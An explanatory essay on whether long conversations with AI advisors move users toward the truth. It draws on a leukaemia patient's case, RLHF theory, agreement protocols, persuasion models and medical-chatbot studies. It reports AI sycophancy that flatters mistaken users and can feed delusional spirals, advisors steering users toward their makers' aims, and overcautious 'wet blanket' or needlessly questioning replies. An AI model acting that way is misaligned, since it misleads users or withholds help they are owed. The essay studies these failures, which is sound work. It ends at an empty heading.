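# Truth-seeking in long conversations with an AI advisor

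## What does it mean for a long conversation with an AI advisor to seek the truth?

An AI advisor is a conversational AI system, such as ChatGPT, Claude or the AI search engine Perplexity, that someone consults about what is true or what to do. Many people now consult the same advisor over many turns (a turn is one message from the user and the advisor's reply), and some pursue a single question for months. Such a conversation is truth-seeking if its procedure tends to move the participants' beliefs towards what the evidence supports. A single answer doesn't show whether the procedure is good, because a bad procedure can reach the right answer by luck and a good one can miss it.

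Joe Riley, a retired neuroscientist in Seattle, had such conversations about his own cancer. The Star's *He warned about the dangers of AI* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times report, and his son Ben Riley's *The role of AI in the death of my father* (2026) tell the story. Joe Riley learned in 2024 that he had chronic lymphocytic leukaemia, a blood cancer that often moves slowly, and that August his oncologist told him it was time to start treatment. He wanted to think about it. He questioned several AI tools, mainly Perplexity, and came to his next appointment convinced that he had Richter's transformation, a rare shift to a much more aggressive cancer, and that the recommended drugs would make it worse. Nothing in his blood tests or scans suggested this. He often read the papers that the tools cited and tried to check them against the summaries. The following July his son wrote to two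 researchers whose work appeared in a Perplexity report. Both replied within hours that Joe Riley should listen to his oncologist, and one could not recognise his own study in the summary. Joe Riley considered the evidence "crystal clear". He began treatment about a year after it was first recommended, by then too frail to take much of it, and died in December 2025.

Ben Riley does not think that AI killed his father, who distrusted hospitals long before he used it and might well have become convinced by some other piece of research. Neither account reprints the exchanges, so an outsider can't tell at which turn the father became firm in his belief. But the case is typical in three ways. The father had private information (things that only one party to a conversation knows), which here included how he felt each morning and his forty years of unexplained illness. The advisor could draw on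 a research literature that he was only partly equipped to judge. And his confidence rose over months in which the medical evidence gave it no support.

*Americans and AI 2026*, a Pew Research Center survey from February (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), found that about half of US adults now use chatbots and roughly a quarter use them daily. Four in ten use them to search for information and one in ten for emotional support. Advice is harder to count because each survey defines it differently. In Uswitch's *Five million Brits harmed by wrong AI advice* (2026), 837 of 2,000 British adults had turned to AI for advice, though this is a price-comparison company's press release and only a rough guide. *Large Language Models in the UK* (Enock and Margetts, 2026) found that 31% of weekly users sought personal and emotional support, including help with decisions, but its online sample was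 unusually comfortable with technology, so the true share may be lower. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) counted conversations instead of people. In about 6% of a large sample, users asked what they should do in their own lives, most often about health or work. For most people, AI is still one source of advice among several. YouGov found that only 8% of Americans go to it first for health information. But in *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025), a British trial with 2,302 participants, 75% of those who discussed a personal matter with GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, for twenty minutes later said they had followed its advice.

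### Where the agreement comes from

Developers first train the model behind an advisor to predict text, using a vast body of writing, until it can continue almost any passage plausibly. This gives the model a great deal of knowledge but no particular manner towards users. The manner comes from the next stage, called post-training. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) describes a common method. People compare pairs of replies, a second model learns to predict which reply people will prefer, and developers use the second model's score as a reward while they adjust the first. Post-training now includes much else, such as synthetic examples that developers generate from a written statement of how the model should behave, but human feedback remains central.

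A rating records what somebody liked on reading a reply. People may like a reply because it is right, or because it feels supportive, or because they share the mistake it endorses. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out what training does with such preferences (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback, the recipe above). On the usual assumption, the chance that a rater prefers reply *A* to reply *B* depends only on the difference between their rewards:

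$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Idealised post-training then multiplies the probability of each reply by $e^{\beta r}$ and rescales, where r is the reply's reward and β is how hard the developers optimise for it. In an invented example, a user states something false, and before this stage the model would agree 30% of the time and correct the user 70% of the time. Raters mildly prefer agreement, choosing it over the correction in 60% of comparisons, which makes the reward gap ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. With β = 1, the odds of agreement grow by half and its probability rises from 30% to 39%. With β = 3, it rises to 59%. If the model had initially agreed only 1% of the time, β = 3 would have raised that to about 3%, so this mechanism increases agreement most where the model was already unsure.

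Shapira and colleagues tested how often publicly available reward models favour agreeing with a user over correcting them. They took factual questions, added a user's mistaken belief or challenge, and had the reward models score 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies to each. Agreement got the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the prompts. On the rest, correction scored higher and stronger optimisation made the AI model *less* likely to agree, so ratings don't reward flattery across the board. Commercial developers use their own reward models, which may be better or worse. There is some evidence from a deployed product. In feedback that Claude users submitted, Sharma and colleagues found above-average rates of thumbs-up for conversations with a moderate or severe potential to distort the user's beliefs, values or actions. In a separate sample of 1.5 million conversations, however,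 fewer than one in a thousand had a severe potential to distort the user's picture of reality.

A model's context is all the text it can draw on when it replies, including the earlier conversation. In ordinary use, the model's parameters stay fixed while it talks to someone, so turn 3 affects turn 40 only because turn 3, or a summary of it, is still in the context. With persistent memory, the system also stores notes about the user and adds them to the context of later conversations. This spares a patient from explaining her illness again every week. But if one of the notes records her self-diagnosis as fact, a new conversation that could have been an easy way to get a second opinion will start from her old conclusion.

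### Sycophancy and calibration

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to side with the user's stated views or wishes at the expense of accuracy. The usual way to distinguish it from ordinary ignorance is to ask the same questions twice. Suppose an advisor gets 10 of 100 questions wrong when the user asks neutrally, and 28 wrong when the user adds a mistaken guess to each. The 18 extra errors are sycophancy. Avoiding sycophancy doesn't require ignoring the user, who may know something relevant. An advisor should change its answer when a patient reports a new symptom, but not when he merely repeats his theory more firmly.

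Anthropic's automatic classifier detected sycophantic behaviour in 9% of conversations in which people sought guidance, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. On these subjects, the advisor hears only one side and can check very little. Disagreeing more does not solve the problem by itself, because an advisor can also be too discouraging. In its 2026 system card (the report a developer issues on a new model's behaviour) for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic recorded much less sycophancy than in Sonnet 4.6 but slightly more "wet blanket" replies, which discourage or moralise too much.

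Calibration is the match between how confident an advisor says it is and how often it is right. An advisor that makes 100 claims at 80% confidence is calibrated at that level if 80 of them are true, and overconfident by 20 points if only 60 are. A calibrated advisor can still be sycophantic. Suppose four in five users are right about their own affairs, and an advisor tells every user, with 80% confidence, that they are right. The advisor is perfectly calibrated, but it doesn't help the users who are wrong and therefore need advice.

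### Three tests of a good conversation

At the end of a long conversation, we can ask whether the user's beliefs are more accurate than when they started, whether their confidence matches the evidence, and whether they can still reason about the matter alone. These are the tests of accuracy, confidence and independence. A user can pass one and fail another more easily than one would expect.

Suppose a woman is weighing a job offer. She begins 55% sure that the new job would suit her better, discusses it with an AI advisor for three weeks, and ends up 95% sure. She takes the job and it does suit her better, so her belief was correct. But everything the advisor knew about either employer came from her, and its replies were largely her own account reworded. She had gained very little evidence, and would probably have become just as sure about a bad job. Someone can also reason properly from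 a lab result that turns out to be a false positive, and end up with justified confidence in something untrue. MDLinx's *Pastor says ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed him* cites an early-stage 2026 study in which AI advice made people more confident and less willing to admit uncertainty, particularly when the advice was wrong. The article is a second-hand source, but confidence that rises most when the advice is wrong is a reason to worry.

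Independence can fail while the other two hold. A man brings the advisor his own theory of why prices rise, and the advisor points out that he has assumed his conclusion. He drops the theory, rightly sure that it was wrong. But if he can't say what the error was, he will repeat it in his next theory and need the advisor to find it again.

Losing a skill may not matter if the advisor is always available. Sharma and colleagues note that someone with GPS loses little by being unable to navigate by the stars. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) argues that a calculator is reliable and replaces one narrow skill, whereas language models are not yet reliable across the subjects people bring to them, and the skills at risk include the general ability to evaluate information. This seems right, but the argument weakens as advisors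 improve and has little force in an emergency. In WBHM's *ChatGPT saved my life*, Bethany Crystal asked ChatGPT about red spots on her legs and was told she needed immediate evaluation for a possible bleeding risk. She had a rare autoimmune disorder that can lower the count of platelets, the cells that help blood to clot. It doesn't count against the exchange that she learned no haematology from it. Being able to manage without the advisor matters most when the question will come up again, or when only the user is in a position to notice that the advice is wrong.

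Riley's conversations failed on accuracy and confidence. It is less clear whether they failed on independence, because he read the papers and argued from them. But a lay reader can confirm that a paper exists and is about the right disease without being able to tell that it doesn't support the claim.

Satisfaction is not on the list. *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Yam, 2026) reports that nearly all Americans who use chatbots for health find the information helpful, and Riley would probably have said the same.

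### What length changes

Long conversations can help because users share more private information, which the advisor can use. Anthropic describes a user who asked whether their text messages were anxious and clingy. An older model changed its answer when the user pushed back. A newer one said that the messages were not clingy, but that the user had described anxious thoughts throughout the conversation, which a single question would not have revealed.

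But errors can compound. If each of ten steps in an argument is 95% reliable, each depends on the one before, and nobody catches a mistake, the conclusion is sound only about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰), even though no single step looked risky. People and AIs do sometimes catch mistakes in real conversations, so this calculation illustrates the risk but doesn't predict how often conclusions will be sound. Errors can also do damage outside the chat. Sharma and colleagues point out that a person who acts on a distorted belief ends up in circumstances that reflect the distortion. Riley's delay left him with a treatment he could no longer tolerate.

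Each message from the user also shapes the advisor's reply, which shapes the user's next message, and all of it stays in the context. Anthropic found sycophancy in 18% of conversations where the user pushed back and in 9% where the user did not. It also tests new models by starting them partway through real conversations in which an older model was sycophantic, and those earlier turns make it harder for the new model to change direction. The advisor's agreement is therefore weaker evidence at the fortieth turn than at the first, because the user has supplied so much of what produced it. In bad cases the result is a delusional spiral, in which the exchange itself increases confidence in a false belief.

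Another factor is trust, an attitude that Ibrahim and colleagues distinguish from over-reliance, the behaviour of following advice that is wrong or following it more readily than its reliability warrants. Months of useful answers would naturally build trust, mostly through answers that are easy to check. Riley asked Perplexity about baseball fixtures and his mortgage before he asked it about leukaemia. He would discover a wrong start time for a Mariners game the same evening, but a wrong account of Richter's transformation can go unnoticed for a year.

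## When does exchanging views bring two parties closer to the truth?

A user and an AI advisor rarely know the same things, so they will often disagree at first, and each has to decide how much weight to give the other's opinion. Economists and computer scientists have worked on this problem since the 1970s. Most of their theory concerns Bayesian reasoners, who start with a probability for every way the world might be (their prior) and revise it by the rules of probability whenever they learn something (which gives their posterior). Nobody reasons quite like that, but the theory shows how a conversation can go wrong even when both parties are clever and honest.

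### Why disagreement should not last

In *Agreeing to Disagree*, Aumann (1976) proved that two people with the same prior must have the same posterior for an event if their posteriors are common knowledge. Common knowledge is a strong requirement, because each person must know the other's posterior, know that the other knows theirs, and so on without end.

Suppose a user and an AI advisor start from the same beliefs but see different evidence, and the user now thinks a claim is 20% likely while the advisor thinks it is 70% likely. The advisor's estimate is evidence for the user, because the advisor must have seen something that moved it to 70%. She revises her estimate, and the advisor uses her new estimate to infer something about what she has seen and revises in turn. As long as both report honestly, they continue until their estimates match, and neither has to learn what the other's evidence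 was.

*Agreeing to Disagree* states the theorem in one sentence, but *People with Common Priors Can Agree to Disagree* (2015) finds four further assumptions in the proof. Two of these are that both parties commonly know which prior they share, and that they commonly know that each revises it correctly. So each party must be rational and also be sure that the other is.

Such a conversation need not be long. In *The Complexity of Agreement*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson showed that two parties can agree within ε with high probability by exchanging only on the order of 1/ε² bits. Getting their figures within 10 percentage points of each other takes something like a hundred bits, give or take a constant factor, however many facts each of them knows. Aaronson also showed how parties with limited computing power could imitate the ideal exchange, but the computation grows so fast as ε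 shrinks that he calls the procedure impractical.

In an example from his paper, Bob puts the chance of useful quantum computers by 2050 at 5%, and Alice replies that she thinks it is 90%. If both are Bayesians with a common prior, she should expect his next estimate to be 90% on average, perhaps a little higher or lower depending on what else he knows. This is strange, because most people in her place would hope to move him only to 10% or 15%. The same mathematics implies that a reasoner's best forecast of their own future opinion is their present one. A user who can predict, before she opens the chat, that she will leave it surer of her theory should therefore be suspicious, because either she ought to be surer already or the conversation isn't giving her evidence.

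### An exchange of predictions, round by round

Collina, Goel and colleagues (2024), in *Tractable Agreement Protocols*, replaced perfect rationality with a condition that can hold for ordinary software and, perhaps, for people. Their example is a doctor working with a predictive model. The model has learned from far more patients than the doctor will ever meet, but the doctor can notice how this patient reacts to touch, which is hard to turn into data. They take one case a day, and each case goes like this:

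1. The model looks at its data and states a prediction, say a 70% chance that a treatment will work.
2. The doctor, who has examined the patient, answers with her own figure, say 50%.
3. If the two figures are within ε of each other, the conversation stops. Otherwise the model revises its prediction in the light of the doctor's, she responds to the new one, and they continue to alternate.
4. When they agree, both see how the case turned out, and they can use the result in later cases.

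The condition that replaces rationality is *conversation calibration*. It requires the doctor to be calibrated separately for each thing that the model might have said just before. Among the days when the model said 70% and the doctor answered 50%, the treatment must work half the time, and likewise for every other pair of figures. The model must meet the same requirement in its replies to her. If $p^{t,k}$ is the $k$th prediction on day $t$ and $y^t$ is the outcome, then for every pair of values $v$ and $v'$

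$$\sum_{t} \mathbf{1}[p^{t,k}=v]\;\mathbf{1}[p^{t,k-1}=v']\,(p^{t,k}-y^t)=0,$$

where the sum runs over the days on which the conversation got as far as round $k$. (The full version allows small errors and groups similar figures together.) This looks back only one message, which makes it much weaker than reasoning correctly about the whole conversation.

It is enough to make the predictions more accurate. On days when the model predicts 70% and the doctor then predicts 50%, outcomes average 0.5, so replacing 0.7 with 0.5 lowers the average squared error by (0.7 − 0.5)², or 0.04. More generally, any round in which the parties are still more than ε apart on at least a fraction δ of all days lowers the average squared error by at least about δε². The error starts at 1 or less and can't fall below zero, so there can be at most about 1/(δε²) such rounds. The parties therefore come within ε of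 each other in about that many rounds on all but a fraction δ of days. If they exchange only recommended actions, such as "operate" or "wait", the bound improves to 1/(δε), and success is measured by the quality of the decisions.

With ε and δ both at 0.1, the first bound is 1,000 rounds and the second is 100. These are worst cases, and a real conversation might settle much sooner. A bigger difficulty is the record that calibration requires. Collina and colleagues give a method for converting any predictive model into a conversation-calibrated one, but the number of past cases that suffices grows as 1/(ε⁶δ³), which at the same settings is on the order of a billion. The benefit is also an average over many cases, so it promises little to a patient with a single decision to make. (Two true Bayesians with a common prior would get similar bounds for a single conversation, with probability 1 −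 δ.)

### Counting the same evidence twice

All this depends on each party working out what evidence lies behind the other's figure. Here is a small invented case in which one of them gets it wrong. A claim starts at even odds. The advisor's evidence favours it 4 to 1, which alone would justify a probability of 80%. The user's private evidence opposes it 6 to 1, which alone would justify about 14%. If the two bodies of evidence are independent, we can multiply the odds:

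$$\frac{4}{1}\times\frac{1}{6}=\frac{4}{6},$$

which is a probability of 40%.

The advisor speaks first and says 80%. The user infers that its evidence favours the claim by 4 to 1, combines this with her own evidence, and correctly answers 40%. Her answer already includes the advisor's evidence, so the advisor should move to 40% as well. If it instead treats her answer as an independent opinion, it multiplies its own odds of 4 to 1 by her 4 to 6, gets 16 to 6, and says 73%. By counting its own evidence twice, it ends up favouring a claim that the combined evidence is against.

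If the user makes the same mistake with the 73%, and they continue like this, the next four figures are 64%, 83%, 89% and 98%. By the last figure, they have counted the advisor's evidence thirteen times and the user's eight. Neither party has lied or tried to please the other. They end up confident in the claim because the advisor spoke first, which gave its evidence extra weight.

An advisor can easily make this mistake in a long chat. The context contains the user's opinions, but usually nothing marks which ones she took from the advisor's replies twenty turns earlier. Persistent memory can remove even the record of those replies if it stores only that the user believes the claim. The user can make the same mistake about the advisor. The woman weighing a job offer in the previous section heard her own account reworded and took it for a second opinion.

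The parties can also rely on the same evidence without knowing it. A forum essay, *Review We Can't Disagree Forever*, gives an example with a coin that lands on one side 90% of the time, though nobody knows which side. Someone flips it twice. Abigail and Benjamin each see one of the two flips, chosen at random, and neither knows which one the other saw. Both see heads, so both are 90% sure that the coin favours heads. When they tell each other this, they should both move to 94%. That figure is a compromise between the two answers they might reach by also saying which flip they saw, which are 90% if it was the same flip and 99% if they saw different ones. Similarly, when a user reads something in an article and then finds that the advisor agrees, the advisor may have learned it from the same article. Asking where the advisor's belief came from would help her more than asking how confident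 the advisor is.

### Agreement without the answer

Even perfect reasoners can exchange opinions and agree without learning anything. Suppose Alice and Bob each privately see a bit, 0 or 1, set by a separate fair coin flip, and want to know whether their bits match. Alice sees a 0, but Bob's bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so she puts the chance of a match at 50%. Bob gives the same estimate for the same reason. Their opinions are now common knowledge and equal, as Aumann's theorem requires, and repeating them adds no information. If Alice tells Bob that her bit is 0, however, he knows whether the bits match. A patient who knows which supplements she takes and an AI advisor that has information on which supplements interfere with her medicine are in roughly this position.

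*Collaborative Prediction* (Collina, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) uses the two-bit example and traces the general point to *We Can't Disagree Forever* (Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis, 1982). The 1982 paper also proves that such cases are rare. With almost any prior, parties who exchange exact probabilities immediately reach the answer they would have reached by pooling all their information. The forum essay shows why, using dice instead of bits. If the question is whether two fair dice match, Alice's probability is one in six whatever she rolls, so Bob learns nothing from it. If the dice are slightly uneven, with chances between 16.4% and 17.0% for the six faces, Bob can work out her roll from her exact probability, but only if she reports the decimal and he knows how to decode it. In ordinary speech, all six figures are "about one in six", so the proof that such cases are rare offers little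 reassurance to a person in a chat.

People share even less information when they exchange recommendations instead of probabilities. *Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably* (Shi, Hussing and colleagues, 2026) analyses a problem in which each new fact can reverse the meaning of the facts before it. In one case, an advisor holds the first and third facts and a user holds the second. Using the first fact, the advisor puts the chance that a plan will succeed at 70%. The user takes the second fact into account and says 55%. From her answer, the advisor can work out the second fact, and therefore what the third one means. The final figure is 45%, so they should drop the plan. If they exchange only verdicts, both first say "go ahead". The advisor can't tell how close the user came to saying no, so it says "go ahead" again. With the facts weighted as in this example, the final verdict is wrong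 a quarter of the time.

*Collaborative Prediction* gives the best general condition so far for agreement to capture what both parties know. Whenever the two parties' combined information would help to predict the outcome, at least one party's information must help a little by itself. The two-bit problem fails this condition because the bits settle the question when combined, but neither helps at all by itself. The condition holds if each fact pushes the prediction up or down by a fixed amount, whatever the other facts are. The protocol then does as well as the best predictor of that kind with access to both parties' information. Collina and colleagues also prove that in some cases, no formula for combining the two parties' first opinions can match what they would reach through conversation.

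In *Computationally Efficient Collaborative Communication Via Regularity-Based Coarsening*, Bedaywi, Emmons and colleagues (2026) are less optimistic about exchanging opinions. They construct problems in which the parties agree immediately on what to do and choose badly. If the best possible conversation would take ten bits, the payoff from instant agreement can be as low as 0.03 on a scale that goes up to 1. The parties may also stop agreeing if they keep talking, and reaching a lasting agreement can take longer than telling each other everything. The researchers instead propose planning what to say. An algorithm sorts each party's possible observations into a few groups that matter for the decision, and each party reports only its group. Whenever a short and useful conversation exists, this method finds a reasonably short one that is nearly as good. But it needs a complete list of what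 each party might have observed and what every action would then be worth, and nobody has such a list for decisions about changing careers or treating cancer.

To tell whether an exchange is going well, an outsider needs to see the evidence and reasons behind the stated opinions. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis (2023) prove in *Rational Dialogues* that any finite series of stated probabilities could come from two perfect reasoners, as long as neither claims complete certainty. For example, they might say 25% four times in a row and then both jump to 75%.

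### When the advisor has other aims

Everything so far assumes that both parties want the user to reach the right answer. But an AI advisor may also serve other goals. Its maker may profit when the user buys something, or its post-training may have rewarded replies that people liked.

Economists call a message *cheap talk* if the sender loses nothing by sending it and the listener can't verify it. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, found that when a better-informed party wants something slightly different from the listener, it reveals only a range in which the truth lies. MIT OpenCourseWare's lecture notes *Cheap Talk* give a simple version in which the listener wants to choose the true value and the better-informed party wants a choice that is higher by a fixed amount. Suppose the right share of a user's savings to invest could be anything from 0 to 100%,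 all equally likely, and her advisor always wants her to invest 10 points more than is good for her. If she believed its exact figures, it would add 10 points to each of them. If she subtracted 10, it would add 20. She can't rely on exact figures, but she can rely on the advisor to say whether the right share is "low" (less than 30%) or "high" (more than 30%). She responds by investing 15% or 65%, the middle of each range. When the right share is exactly 30%, the advisor wants her to invest 40%, which is equally far from both. When the right share is lower, 15% is closer to what the advisor wants, so it gains nothing by saying "high".

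These two words still reduce her expected squared error by about 63%, so a biased advisor can be worth consulting. With a bias of 25 points or more, she learns nothing from any message. The lecture notes show that the bias also hurts the advisor, because in this version both parties prefer whichever arrangement conveys the most information, and the bias prevents them from having it.

An exchange works differently when the user can check the advisor's evidence. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts cheap talk with models in which a speaker can hold back information but can't lie about it. An advisor that links to its sources is closer to the speaker in those models, but only if the user can judge the sources. Joe Riley could open the papers that Perplexity cited, but this did not protect him on the claims that mattered most.

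An advisor can mislead without lying. Kamenica and Gentzkow show this in *Bayesian Persuasion* with the example of a prosecutor and a judge. Out of 100 defendants, 30 are guilty. The judge convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence, and the prosecutor wants as many convictions as possible. He must report truthfully what his investigation finds, but he can choose how to investigate. His best design incriminates all 30 guilty defendants and 30 of the 70 innocent ones. Each of these 60 is as likely to be guilty as innocent, so the judge convicts them all. She knows how the investigation works and reasons perfectly, yet she is right in 70 cases out of 100, the same as if she had acquitted everybody without hearing any evidence.

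*Quantifying Theoretical AI Alignment Guarantees* (Yachbes and Tardos, 2026) applies the same idea to an AI. A user has to guess the answers to several yes-or-no questions, and an advisor that knows all the answers wants her to say yes as often as possible. If the answers are unrelated, she does no better with the advisor than without it. If they are related, the advisor can't push one answer without revealing something about the others, so she may gain, but by at most half of the gap between her score alone and a perfect score. For example, someone who would get six out of ten right by herself can expect at most eight with the advisor.

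Consulting several advisors may help more. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2025) extends the persuasion model to long conversations with several advisors, none of which shares the user's aims. Imagine that each drug company offers doctors an advisor designed to help patients but also to favour the company's own drugs. No single advisor is trustworthy, but their biases cancel out on average. If some weighted average of the advisors' aims matches the user's, and a perfectly aligned advisor could have led her to the best decision, she can reach that decision by consulting them all. This holds once each company has settled on its best strategy given what the others do. In survey data, Collina and colleagues found that a weighted mix of language models' opinions matched individual people's views better than any one model did. But averaging can't remove a bias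 that all the advisors share, and if every company trains its model on what users like to hear, a second chatbot may just agree with the first.

### How far real users and advisors fall short

A common prior may be the least important of the theory's requirements. A language model and a retired neuroscientist don't share one, but *Tractable Agreement Protocols* shows that calibrated parties can do without it. Calibration is harder to achieve. Shi and colleagues gave pairs of AI agents different halves of a small maze and had them exchange messages over four rounds to choose each move. For three of the four OpenAI models they tested, including GPT-5, sending probabilities worked no better than sending only a choice of move, and for the fourth it helped only a little. The researchers then used 100 practice mazes to learn a correction for the stated probabilities that took into account what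 the other agent had just said. This at least doubled the average success rate. Part of the gain arose because the right move in these mazes is nearly always down or right. For GPT-5.4-nano, a simple rule that overrode any preference for up or left did about as well as the learned correction, though for GPT-5 the correction did slightly better. The models were older and mostly small, and current ones may state their confidence better. But this kind of correction requires many past cases with known answers, which hardly anyone has for the questions on which people most want advice.

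In a separate test, Shi and colleagues trained small networks on the mazes and distorted their messages, making them overconfident and pulling each one towards the previous speaker's message. Performance got worse with every round. This distortion is a simple form of sycophancy, so the result suggests that a longer conversation with a sycophantic advisor could do more harm than a short one.

Users also fall short, though there is less to measure because few of them state probabilities. Aaronson lists some reasons Aumann's conclusion doesn't hold for people: they discard evidence they dislike, argue for sport, hide what they really think, and suspect others of doing the same. He cites a survey in which 94% of professors rated themselves better than their average colleague. People who think like this will give too little weight to an advisor's disagreement and probably too much to its agreement.

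To avoid double counting, both parties need to know where their beliefs came from. People forget this within days, and a language model usually can't trace a claim to the texts it learned from, unless it has just looked them up. Exchanging evidence as well as conclusions remedies the two-bit problem, but it also takes some skill. When the agents in the maze experiment sent each other their full responses, they almost never succeeded, so more text doesn't always provide more usable information.

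Some reward models tend to favour agreeing with a mistaken user, which is the kind of bias in aims that cheap-talk models describe. The cheap-talk models treat only the advisor as biased, but a user who hopes for a particular answer can leave out a symptom that counts against it, and the advisor has no way of knowing this.

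## How is knowledge from the user, the advisor and several fields combined?

A user can also leave out a symptom because she doesn't know it matters. She knows the details of her case, such as which pills she takes and when the pain began, but the advisor knows the general literature, including which details would change the answer. The details of a case matter a great deal in medicine. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues, 2026) cites a classic study of 80 new outpatients. In 66 cases, the diagnosis doctors reached from the referral letter and the patient's own account matched their final diagnosis.

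### Facts that only one person knows

Suppose a patient and an AI advisor are choosing between two drugs. Both know the same three points in favour of drug A. The patient alone knows two points in favour of drug B, and the advisor alone knows two others. If every point matters equally, the patient and the advisor each prefer A by three points to two, although all the points together favour B by four to three. They agree from the start, so neither sees any reason to keep talking, and they choose the wrong drug.

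Psychologists call this a hidden profile. Garold Stasser and William Titus introduced such tasks in 1985 to study how groups pool information, and found that people mostly discuss what everyone already knows and miss what only one member knows. *Consilience* (2026) cites a 2012 meta-analysis, which pooled earlier experiments and also found that groups talked much more about shared facts than about private ones. These groups were significantly less likely to find the right answer than groups whose members all had the full information. *Bringing Everyone to the Table* (2025) points out that voting or averaging people's first opinions doesn't help either, because each opinion leaves out what the others know.

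An AI can help a group combine its members' knowledge even if it doesn't know the answer. In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026) had 138 groups of three choose the best of three candidates for a university post by online chat. Each candidate had ten ratings. All three members saw four of them, and each member saw two more that the others didn't. In two thirds of the groups, OpenAI's GPT-5 followed the chat and occasionally stepped in to summarise the discussion, prompt a quiet member or make the case for a neglected candidate. It could not see the ratings. All three members picked the best candidate in 33% of groups without this help and in 57% of groups with it.

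Some of that gain may come from better coordination, because a group's choice counted as correct only if it was unanimous, and groups with a facilitator were unanimous far more often. The groups still shared little of what they knew. Groups without a facilitator mentioned an average of 1.7 of the six private ratings for the best candidate, and those in which GPT-5 addressed everyone together mentioned 2.3. Groups of AI models have similar trouble. *Consilience* describes HiddenBench, a 2025 set of 65 such tasks, on which 15 models often settled on a wrong answer although they jointly had enough information to find the right one. Larger models and better reasoners did not reliably do better.

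### What gets lost between patient and chatbot

A large experiment at Oxford shows how much knowledge can be lost even between one user and one advisor. Andrew Bean and colleagues gave 1,298 people in the UK medical scenarios from a set of ten developed by doctors, and asked them to name the likely condition and decide what to do, such as calling an ambulance or seeing a GP. Some participants used one of three 2024 models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), while a control group used a search engine or whatever else they would normally use. According to Nature Asia's *LLMs may not improve public medical decision-making* (2026), when the researchers gave the scenarios directly to the models, the models named the right condition 94.9% of the time and a suitable next step 56.3% of the time. People using the same models did so less than 34.5% and less than 44.2% of the time, which was no better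 than the control group.

The models had the medical knowledge and the participants had the facts of the case, but together they did far worse than a model that had both. University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (2026) lists three reasons. Users often didn't know what to tell the model, small differences in wording led to very different answers, and the replies mixed good and bad advice that users couldn't tell apart. The researchers inspected only 30 conversations by hand, so it isn't clear how much each problem contributed. The participants were also acting out somebody else's illness. A real patient can notice things that a scenario leaves out, but may be too frightened or too ill to describe them well.

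If users don't know what to say, the advisor can interview them. Researchers at Google (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026, *SymptomAI*) tested this on real symptoms by randomly assigning 13,917 Fitbit app users to five versions of an advisor that runs on Gemini. One version let the user guide the conversation, as most chatbots do, and the other four asked for more information before giving a final list of possible conditions. These four were on average about 28% more accurate, measured by whether the right condition was among the top five suggestions. Standard questions from medical training worked about as well as questions the model chose itself, so asking questions seems to have mattered more than exactly how the advisor chose them.

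This result has two limits. Only 1,228 participants reported a clinician's diagnosis to check the advisor against. The study also scored the advisor's list, whereas the Oxford experiment scored what people concluded after reading the replies, so better interviewing might recover only part of the loss that Bean and colleagues found. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026), a smaller trial, also found an advantage for structure. Clinicians judged that conversations with a structured agent fitted each patient's health context better than conversations with a chatbot that had minimal instructions.

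### When do advisors ask?

By default, models seldom ask users to clarify ambiguous questions. In *Knowing but Not Showing*, Su and Cardie (2026) gave ten models questions with more than one possible meaning, such as "Who played Annie?", which has different answers for the films of 1982, 1999 and 2014. When asked whether such a question was ambiguous, most models recognised that it was in well over half of cases. When simply given the question, they nearly always answered it, and even the model that asked for clarification most often did so only about 5% of the time. They asked even less often when also given relevant Wikipedia passages. Su and Cardie suspect that training causes this, because an answer looks more helpful to raters than a question does. The models they tested are old (GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 are among the newest), but newer models still tend to answer without asking.

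In July 2026, Hua and colleagues tested three more recent models, chosen to approximate ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. They wrote four cases that begin with a vague message and become more alarming over later turns. In one, a vomiting patient suspects food poisoning and only later reveals having diabetes and skipping an insulin injection, which can be life-threatening. In 9 of the 12 first replies, the models gave home-care advice before the patient had answered any questions. In many of these replies, the models did ask questions, but at the end, where a sick person might not read them.

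A short instruction to ask before advising reduced the 9 to zero, but only one of the three models then asked the vomiting patient the question that mattered, about chronic illness or regular medication, in its first reply. None had asked it without the instruction. This is a small demonstration, with one run per model and case, but it suggests that interviewing well takes more than asking questions first.

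A question is worth asking if the user can answer it and some plausible answer would change the advice. For example, it is worth asking a vomiting patient about regular medication, but usually not which restaurant they ate at, because the answer would rarely change the advice. Models can ask too many questions or too few. *LHAW* (2026) studied AI agents completing long tasks from incomplete instructions. GPT-5.2 asked needless questions in 38% of the trials in which it asked any, while Gemini models were the most likely to ask too little.

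The user often can't supply a missing detail because she doesn't know the field's vocabulary or what limits to put on the question. In *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026) studied how junior researchers used a deep research agent, an AI that searches for documents, reads them and writes a report with citations. They compared the researchers' first questions with their later, improved versions. In 45% of 176 cases, the first version left out a limit such as the period or population, and in 37% it lacked a technical term.

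Wen and colleagues then removed such details from complete questions and gave them to three agents, including GPT-5.4 with search tools. The reports met fewer of the original questioner's needs, but their citations supported the claims about as often as before, so the agents were writing well-supported answers to somewhat different questions. Most of the time they showed no sign of noticing that anything was missing. When they did notice, they usually stated an assumption instead of asking.

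### When the details arrive one at a time

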